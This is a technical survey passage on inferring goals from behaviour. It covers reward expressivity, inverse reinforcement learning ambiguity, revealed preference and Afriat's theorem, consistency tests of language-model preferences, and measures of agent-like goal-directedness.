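A reward that depends on actions can single out any one deterministic policy. But many tasks allow several ways of behaving and forbid the rest. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when a reward can express such a task. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The reward could depend only on the state, the action and the next state. For each type of task, they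 found examples that no such reward can express.

In one example, an agent with two actions must take each action in exactly one of two states. Two policies do this. If both are optimal and the agent visits both states, then both actions are optimal in each state. The two policies that take the same action everywhere are then optimal too, although they fail the task.

Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A reward that made all four straight-line policies optimal from every square would have to make every move optimal in every square, so a zigzag would do equally well. The task requires each move to match the ones before it, but the reward cannot depend on earlier moves.

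Some of these tasks become expressible under a weaker standard, which requires the acceptable policies to beat all others but not to tie for best. Suppose the only forbidden policy takes action 2 in both states. Making the three acceptable policies equally good would make the forbidden one equally good too. A small penalty for action 2 in each state meets the weaker standard, because the forbidden policy incurs it most often.

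Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy would visit each state, and does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to search for a reward that separates the two groups. When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express. Expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike.

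Their impossibility proofs are counterexamples and do not provide a general criterion. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), three later papers give necessary and sufficient conditions for particular kinds of task and reward.

### Learning rules as gradient descent

A learning rule changes a system's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and here too a description as optimisation is nearly always available. Gradient descent is the standard learning rule in machine learning. It adjusts the parameters in the direction in which a loss, a measure of error, falls fastest. Which direction that is depends on how one measures the size of a step. *Natural* gradient descent allows this measure to vary with the parameters θ, so that

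θ′ = −M⁻¹∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest by the ordinary measure. M is a symmetric matrix that gives each step a positive length.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that a wide class of effective learning rules have this form. A rule is effective if it lowers some loss over a window of time. The loss may rise temporarily, as long as its average over a moving window falls.

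The proof constructs M directly. Let g be the rule's update and let y = −∇L. If the update lowers the loss, yᵀg is positive. Now define

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σuᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying g by M gives y, because the uᵢ terms vanish. M also gives every step a positive length, so it has an inverse, and g = M⁻¹y = −M⁻¹∇L.

The spiral rule reduces the loss (x² + y²)/2, but no fixed way of measuring steps makes it steepest descent. At the point (1, 0), the ordinary downhill direction is (−1, 0), and the spiral moves along (−1, −1), 45 degrees away. If we define the squared length of a small step (a, b) there as 1.5a² − ab + 0.5b², then (−1, −1) becomes the direction of steepest descent. The same formula, rotated to match the point, works at every other point. Shoji and colleagues do the same for stable linear systems in general and for a small network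 that learned to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, a method that sends errors back through fixed random connections.

How far M must distort ordinary distance is more informative than the fact that some M exists. If the update lies at an angle ψ from the ordinary downhill direction, then the largest stretching factor in M must exceed the smallest by a ratio of at least

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

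The ratio is 1 for ordinary gradient descent and about 5.8 for the spiral, and it grows without limit as ψ approaches 90 degrees.

For rules that update in steps, the result holds only if the steps are small enough, and for random rules it holds only on average. Shoji and colleagues conjecture that every sequence of updates with an overall improvement has this form, and conclude that their findings support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. That conclusion seems too strong, because they construct M from the update itself, much as the trivial cost is constructed from the rule. The loss is also not unique, since the same update lowers any loss whose downhill direction is less than 90 degrees from it, and each of those losses has a matching M.

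### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They identified degeneracy as the key difficulty, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same policy. In the two-state example, "go to A and stay there" is optimal for every state-based reward with R(A) ≥ R(B), including constant rewards.

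Rewards that depend on actions bring another source of ambiguity, called potential-based shaping. For any function Φ of the state, called a potential, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ without changing the best policy. Over a whole discounted run, the added amounts cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. The xv term that could be added to the (1, 1) cart's cost works in the same way.

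Shaped rewards can look very different from the originals. Let the reward be 1 for each step that starts in A and 0 for each step that starts in B, with γ = 0.9. Now apply a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Switch from A to B | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | −10 |

Staying in A forever is worth 10, while moving to B for good is worth only 10 − 9 = 1, because the big reward for leaving just compensates for the losses that follow. The last column is therefore misleading on its own, since it suggests that the system should leave A and never return.

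The same ambiguity affects linear-quadratic control. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, prove that the state weights in general cannot be identified from behaviour, even if the effort weights are known. Their example amounts to a cart whose position x changes by its velocity v at each time step. Adding a small multiple of v² + 2xv to the cost x² + u² leaves the optimal rule unchanged, because x² changes by exactly v² + 2xv during the step.

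### When the system may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the system is optimal. If it can also make mistakes, many more goals could explain its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to decide which planner and which reward produced it.

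Consider a student who watches television every evening until the night before an exam and then revises until dawn. All of the following pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

| What the student wants | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| To pass without much stress | Plans ahead, but gives too much weight to today's effort |
| Nothing at all | Carries out this routine whatever the reward |
| To follow exactly this routine | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
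| To avoid exactly this routine | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To fail with a lot of stress | Plans as in the top row, but as if wanting the opposite |

Most people would choose the reading in the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three rows degenerate pairs, and an observer can construct them for any policy. The bottom row reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner in the top row, so the two reversals cancel.

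Someone who wants to help the student would send a reminder two weeks before the exam if they accepted the top row, but would hide the textbooks if they accepted the bottom row. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, every reward is compatible with the behaviour. For any policy a helper adopts, there is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the maximum possible.

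Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out degenerate planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. In any pair that fits the student, applying the planner to the reward generates the student's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, such as "reward 1 for doing this", so it comes close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short program.

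It is harder to show that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. Their main argument is that a sensible pair specifies which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, which the behaviour alone does not. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair has to include this effect as a bias and specify its size, but it must not include paying more for better chocolate as a bias. People disagree about such judgements, and even change their own minds.

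This argument is not conclusive, because a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people really do work by something like wanting and planning. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the sensible pair to produce the policy. But the problem of signs would remain. Simplicity could at best separate the student who wants to pass from the student who wants to fail by the length of a couple of minus signs, which is a weak basis for deciding which goal to help the student achieve.

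Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

### How beliefs and goals trade off

Even a perfectly rational agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, and an observer may know as little about the beliefs as about the goals. McGregor and colleagues point out that an observer can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the agent's beliefs, or infer beliefs without knowing something about its preferences.

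In the simplest decisions, only the product of probability and benefit matters. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever the probability she assigns to rain, multiplied by the benefit of staying dry, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. Believing that rain is 20% likely, with a benefit of 10, leads to the same choice as believing it is 50% likely, with a benefit of 4. We therefore cannot tell from her choice whether she thinks rain is likely or places a high value on staying dry.

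Restricting goals to states loses its effect if the agent can have any beliefs. An agent that stays in B may prefer B, or it may prefer A and believe that the switch is broken. Even "always switch" is uniquely optimal if the agent believes, even wrongly, that each switch has, say, a 10% chance of leading to a third state, C, that is permanent and better than A and B.

Decision theorists who derive a utility function from coherent preferences avoid part of this problem because they start with the preferences. The success-signal framework starts with behaviour alone, and its environments combine beliefs and goals, which McGregor and colleagues say they cannot easily separate. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as known and assumes that the agent knows it too.

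### What several environments reveal

With that assumption, an observer can learn much more by watching the same agent in different environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. This takes only a small number of experiments, which grows logarithmically. The observer still can't determine a constant added to all rewards or a positive factor multiplying them, but neither affects what is optimal.

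Changing the environment helps an observer measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. It starts in B and can either stay there for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Set the reward of C at 0 and that of A at 1. If the reward of B is 0.3, the agent gambles whenever p exceeds 0.3. By varying p, the observer can halve the range in which this threshold lies with each experiment, so ten experiments locate it to within about a thousandth.

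Testing the agent at only one value of p would leave many rewards possible. Testing several values narrows the range and also rules out rewards that merely restate the agent's behaviour. The agent stays in B at p = 0.2 but gambles at p = 0.4, so no single reward for "the prescribed action in B" fits both cases. Such a reward would fit if the state included p, which is the problem of rich states again. The thermostat, by contrast, kept its thresholds in the draughtier house, so a reward for following its rule fits it in both houses.

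Some theorems apply to agents that choose partly at random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, or entropy, so that they take better actions more often but not always. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s. With a bonus of standard size, the rewards that fit this behaviour in one environment are

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

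where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of V at the next state. V can be any function of the state, so the ambiguity is exactly that of potential-based shaping.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that this ambiguity disappears, except for a constant, if the observer sees the agent pursue the same reward under two discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. The two-state world shows how discounting does this. Suppose that two rewards both fit the behaviour, and let d be the difference between them for a given move. By the formula above, d must equal W(s) − γW(s′) for some function W, which may depend on γ. For staying put, this is (1 − γ)W(s). Call its value a in state A and b in state B. For switching from A to B, the difference is then

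b + (a − b)/(1 − γ)

The difference between the two rewards cannot depend on the discount rate. If the expression for this difference has the same value at two different rates, a must equal b, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a test that an observer can apply before trusting an inferred reward. With a finite number of states, the environments and discount rates identify the reward up to a constant if and only if a certain matrix has high enough rank. The paper also gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous. An observer can therefore predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying a single reward, as long as the remaining candidates all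 imply the same behaviour there.

These theorems assume that the agent has the same goal in every environment and knows how each one works, and that the observer knows how the agent plans. If the agent misunderstood the odds of the gamble, the threshold of 0.3 would reflect its mistake as well as its preference. Observing the agent in a new environment also doesn't distinguish maximising a reward from minimising the negative of that reward, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment.

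Knowledge of the planner has to come from somewhere else, or from assumptions. Many algorithms assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes at random and serious mistakes less often. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these algorithms go wrong when people repeat the same kind of mistake. If the student skipped revision night after night, such an algorithm would infer a love of television. Other researchers specify a few possible biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the biases and preferences together. This can work if the student's actual bias is on the list.

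## What patterns of choice can rule out

For every deterministic rule, there is some reward that fits it, as long as rewards may depend on actions or be the same everywhere. Economists who study shoppers allow fewer goals, so a few purchases can show that none of the permitted goals fits. They ask whether the purchases could maximise a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better bundles of goods. The utility may depend only on the quantities in the bundle, must stay the same from one purchase to the next, and must increase with those quantities.

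Economists call this method revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950, Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Varian set out the practical tests in 1982.

### Two purchases that no utility explains

Suppose a shopper has 5 to spend on apples and pears and can buy any fraction of a fruit. Prices change between two days:

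| Price of an apple, a pear | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 apple and 2 pears |
| 2, 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 apples and 1 pear |

On the first day the shopper bought 1 apple and 2 pears, but could have bought 2 apples and 1 pear and spent the remaining 1 on more fruit. Since more is better, that larger bundle would have been better than 2 apples and 1 pear alone. The shopper still chose 1 apple and 2 pears, and so must value them above 2 apples and 1 pear. By the same argument, the second day's purchase implies the reverse, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

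The general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Let xₜ be the bundle a shopper buys at prices pₜ. It is directly revealed preferred to another purchase xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ). It is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. GARP requires that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, xₜ was not strictly cheaper than xₛ when the shopper bought xₛ.

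Afriat's theorem, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, presents it, makes three statements equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
3. The purchases maximise some continuous, concave utility function in which more is better.

Here uₜ is the utility of the purchase on day t, and λₜ is the value of a little extra money that day. For the shopper above, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

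When the inequalities have a solution, the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all observations t is a suitable utility for any bundle x. For example, a shopper buys 3 apples and 1 pear when apples are cheap, and 1 apple and 3 pears when pears are cheap. Each bundle costs 5 on the day it is bought and 7 on the other day, so the shopper could never have bought the other bundle for the same money. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 gives, apart from a constant, the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of pears. This utility is built from the observed prices, much as the trivial cost is copied from the rule, but some shoppers' choices allow no such utility.

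Whether purchases can rule out a utility function depends largely on the restrictions placed on it. If more need not be better, a constant utility fits every purchase. If the utility may depend on prices, it can rank the observed bundle highest on each day. Budgets must also cross for purchases to violate GARP. A shopper who faces the same prices with a growing income, and spends all of it, cannot violate it. Andrews notes that purchases that fit a utility in which some nearby bundle is always better also fit a concave one, so requiring concavity rules out nothing more.

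A violation rules out exact maximisation of one fixed utility of the permitted kind. The shopper may still have a goal. For example, they may have bought fruit for a different friend each day, or misread a price.

### Measuring the failure and the difficulty of the test

One careless purchase can violate GARP, so economists also measure how far the purchases are from satisfying it. Afriat's efficiency index does this by counting one bundle as directly revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e that leaves no violation. In the example, each rejected bundle would have cost 4 of the 5 spent, so the index is 0.8. A common reading is that the shopper wasted up to a fifth of the budget, though Andrews reports that Federico Echenique has criticised such interpretations.

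The index can also equal 1 when the choices violate GARP. Suppose both fruits cost 1 on the first day and the shopper, now with 3 to spend, still buys 1 apple and 2 pears. The other bundle would have cost exactly the same, so GARP still fails because of the second day. But any e below 1 removes the first day's comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range.

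Shrinking a budget towards zero makes sense only if more is better. For surveys in which people may have an ideal amount of something, *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) instead measures consistency by the largest fraction of choices that one utility function can explain. On this measure, the shopper in the table scores one half.

A high score means little if almost anybody would get one. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking this with simulated shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets. Suppose they pick every point on the budget line with equal probability. On the first day of the example they can buy between 0 and 5 apples, and their bundle would have been affordable on the second day only if it contains fewer than 5/3 apples, which happens a third of the time. The chance is the same for the second day's bundle at the first day's prices. A violation requires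 each bundle to be affordable on the other day, so only one random shopper in nine fails. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence of maximisation. With five purchases at each pair of prices, about 75% of random shoppers would fail.

### Random shoppers with orderly averages

This random shopper comes from Gary Becker's 1962 article *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, experimenters only later began to test rational choice against it. Becker wanted to show how much order a budget can produce without rationality.

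If an apple costs p, a shopper who spends a budget of 5 at random buys anything from 0 to 5/p apples, and 2.5/p on average. Doubling the price halves average purchases, so the demand curve slopes downwards, as textbook theory predicts. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, adds that with two goods the average choices satisfy the weak axiom, Samuelson's original consistency condition. They also match the choices of someone who maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, since that person spends half the budget on each and so buys 2.5/p apples. An economist who saw only the averages would recover this utility function, although none of the random shoppers has it.

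Becker's other irrational consumers follow habit and try to keep buying what they bought before (Peck 2004, *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*). Their demand for a good still falls when its relative price rises, because they can no longer afford some of the old combinations of goods and on the whole buy less of the one that now costs more (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*).

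Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not removed rationality, since his consumers still take market prices as given. This is a fair point about markets, but it does not change the arithmetic of the averages.

### Whether utility is anything more than a summary

Even if a single shopper's choices pass a demanding test, economists disagree about what the fitted utility describes. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did not treat utility as a psychological quantity. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended a modern version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, in which utility summarises choices and evidence about brains can neither confirm nor refute an economic model. A commentator at Econlib (2006) accepted that two fields cannot contradict each other if they are about different things, but thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to simply defining economics as separate from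 the study of brains.

Amartya Sen argued that choices alone do not even settle what counts as inconsistent. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Judged by the fruit alone, the guest prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. The behaviour makes sense if the guest dislikes taking the last apple, but we cannot learn that from a list of what was eaten.

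The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are mental states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. Romeo takes poison beside a sleeping Juliet because he thinks she is dead, so it would be absurd to infer from this choice that he prefers death to a life with her.

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, argue that behavioural economists still mostly use as-if models, even though they set out to make economics psychologically realistic. Models such as prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting add parameters to a utility function so that it fits people's choices better, but they don't specify a realistic process that would produce those choices. Friedman could have defended these models with the same argument he used for his billiard player example.

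We can resolve part of this dispute by distinguishing whether an as-if objective fits the choices from whether that objective is present in the chooser. Gul and Pesendorfer need only an objective that fits. Hausman requires preferences to be present in the chooser and to help cause its choices, which a consistency test cannot establish.

### Consistency tests on language models

Researchers now run such tests on language models. In an early example, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that the tasks used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so harder tests are possible.

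Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, dropped the budgets and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They had 500 outcomes and put each question in both orders, usually ten times. They then gave each outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utility with mean μ and variance σ². A model should then choose x over y with probability

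Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved with the models' general ability. In the most capable ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so Bronars would have had no complaint. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

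Mazeika and colleagues also reworded and translated the questions for GPT-4o and its smaller version, and the fitted utilities barely changed. The order of the options mattered more. Between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. But it chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose, which justifies averaging over the two orders.

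*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides some support for this. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. Once the results were corrected for position, every model avoided portfolios with both lower expected return and higher risk, and between 86% and 100% of the chains tested were transitive. Position influenced choices mainly when the options were nearly or exactly equal. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. On an index where 1 means no such effect, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

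The order of presentation has had much larger effects on moral choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, each violating a different one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model faced six sets of cases in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, one ranking of the principles agreed with the model's majority choice for every pair. Random majorities on 21 pairs would form a ranking by chance in about one set in 400. But only 8 sets had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair. Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

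When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models gained a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Yet, as with Becker's crowd but within a single model, the averages had a structure that matched none of the individual sets. Averaging over orders in *Utility Engineering* could also create such a structure, though this is less of a worry where a model gives the same answer in both orders. Wasson and colleagues read the first word of each answer with reasoning switched off, so their result may not carry over to models that reason before they choose.

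Alternatively, one model may contain several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had a single ranking with independent noise, and chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

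A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking, although the number of rankings needed varied a lot. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, so mixtures probably improve on a single ranking without fully explaining the choices. Chawla and colleagues say they mean these rankings only in the "as if" sense.

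Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new options. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and weakened the main attraction of each in three steps and strengthened it in three, which gave 100 ladders of seven versions. Each version competed against 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one against the same rival. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladder-and-rival combinations passed on average, with a range from 10% to 80%. The models still picked the better version 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

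This test is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. The choices mostly moved in the right direction. The results are a bigger problem for the claim that coherence grows with scale. With reasoning off, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41% from smallest to largest. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, so it helped more than size did.

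### What a consistent ranking leaves open

Because Afriat's theorem works in both directions, a chooser who satisfies GARP has passed every test of utility maximisation that those purchases allow. Andrews stresses that the utility could still be anything. A program that always picks the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, apart from ties, but its choices would depend only on the length of the descriptions, even when the outcomes involved kayaks or poverty.

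Consistent choices also do not show how the chooser arrives at them. Buchanan and Foster calculated choices from a utility function with a specified level of risk aversion and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reproduce them. After training, the model's choices closely matched the target. The model might have learned to calculate that utility, or training might have adjusted its answers directly, as with the cart whose engineer stored only two numbers.

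If the utility guides a model's behaviour in general, it should also affect what the model does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this, though still only in choices between outcomes. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences models show in their choices also affect the quality of their work. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred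 the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

The models had room to improve, because urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect, since entries produced for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries produced for no stated cause. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may treat all ordinary requests alike, whatever the prize. Either way, the utilities that predicted their choices so well had no detectable effect on the quality of their work.

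## When a goal describes behaviour better than a list of rules

A fitted utility can be a good summary of a language model's choices even if it has no effect inside the model. *Utility Engineering* used two numbers for each of 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers in all, to predict choices among 124,750 possible pairs. A utility copied from the choices one by one would have been no shorter than the list of choices. This suggests that as-if objectives in general are worth using when they are shorter than a direct account of inputs and outputs, or predict better.

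In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made a similar distinction between abstract objects. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and so is Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. Physicists can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict whether it will tip over, but nobody can predict anything from the lost sock centre. Dennett suggested that centres of gravity are real because they are in some way good abstract objects.

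Information theory measures both the brevity and the accuracy of a hypothesis in bits. With a suitable code, recording an event to which the hypothesis gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The total description length is therefore the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the record of whatever it failed to predict. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 40 squares, with four possible moves in each. Listing its move in every square takes 80 bits. If it always takes the only shortest path to one particular square, its moves can instead be described by naming that square, which takes 5.3 bits. The shorter description also requires a program that finds shortest paths, which matters a great deal to the comparison.

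### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function it optimises. A falling stone is at the device extreme and AlphaGo's policy network is at the agent extreme, with the thermostat in between. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict.

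An observer rarely knows which device or which agent to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Every candidate device gives the observed actions some probability, and the weighted average of these is the device mixture, D. The agent mixture, A, is the same kind of average over goals. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

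The experiment uses a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's action depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last action, which makes 24 possible situations. The device mixture learns what the triangle does in each situation. It gives the first action in a situation probability 1/4, and if the triangle has taken the same action all n times so far, it gives that action probability (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. An agent knows the map and has one of the balloons as its goal. It chooses a best move except a fraction ε of the time, and the agent mixture averages over all values of ε and all four goals.

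For example, suppose the triangle is already facing down a corridor with one balloon at the far end and the other balloons behind it, and takes five steps forward. The device mixture gives this path a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8, or 1/56. An agent with the right goal takes this path with probability 1/6, averaged over ε. That goal has a weight of 1/4, so the total for the agent is 1/24, plus a negligible amount from the other goals. The odds are 7 to 3 that the triangle is an agent.

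The table gives results for six longer paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a score one unit lower multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
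| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent over a device by more than 900 to 1. The path with 30 wasted steps favours the agent even more, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes everything the wall-following triangle does, so there is no need to say that it wants to avoid walls.

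The last two rows show how much the result depends on the candidate descriptions, since Bayes' rule compares only those included. The score of 30.3 comes from agents that may switch goals, with a probability that shrinks over time. For agents that keep a single goal, the score is 92.1, and the same path looks like a device's. The random path is attributed to a device with 92% probability, but a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, better than either the device or the agent description.

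### Who pays for the planner

The most general choice of candidates is every program a computer can run, each with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Orseau and colleagues point out a difficulty with this universal prior. One of the programs is an interpreter that computes what an agent with a given goal would do. Combined with a goal, the interpreter maps inputs to outputs, so it is a device. The shortest description of an agent as a device is therefore longer than the description of its goal by at most the length of the interpreter.

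Suppose a path-finding program takes 500 bits and the robot has a different target on each of a thousand 40-square grids. A list of its moves takes 80,000 bits, while the agent description, which names only the targets, takes about 5,300. But a device description that includes the path-finder takes only about 5,800 bits, so the agent description can never be more than 500 bits shorter, however many grids we add. Likewise, we could describe a Go-playing device with a short program that searches for winning moves rather than with AlphaGo's long list of weights.

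This weakens the distinction between the two labels more than it weakens the case for goals. On the thousand grids, the shortest device description is a planner plus a list of targets, so the targets appear in the best description under either label. A plain list of moves is more than 74,000 bits longer.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. A device that searches through Go positions then receives a large penalty. But their formula does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. As a possible remedy, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. Whether to penalise planning, and how heavily, depends on the observer's own computing power. They accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

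### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the rival device and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps:

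1. Choose the decision to explain, the information on which it depends, and a utility function. Here the utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For each level of average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This allows for agents of every level of skill without assuming anything else about them.
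3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the mouse, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices.
4. Subtract the same average for a policy that picks every action with equal probability.

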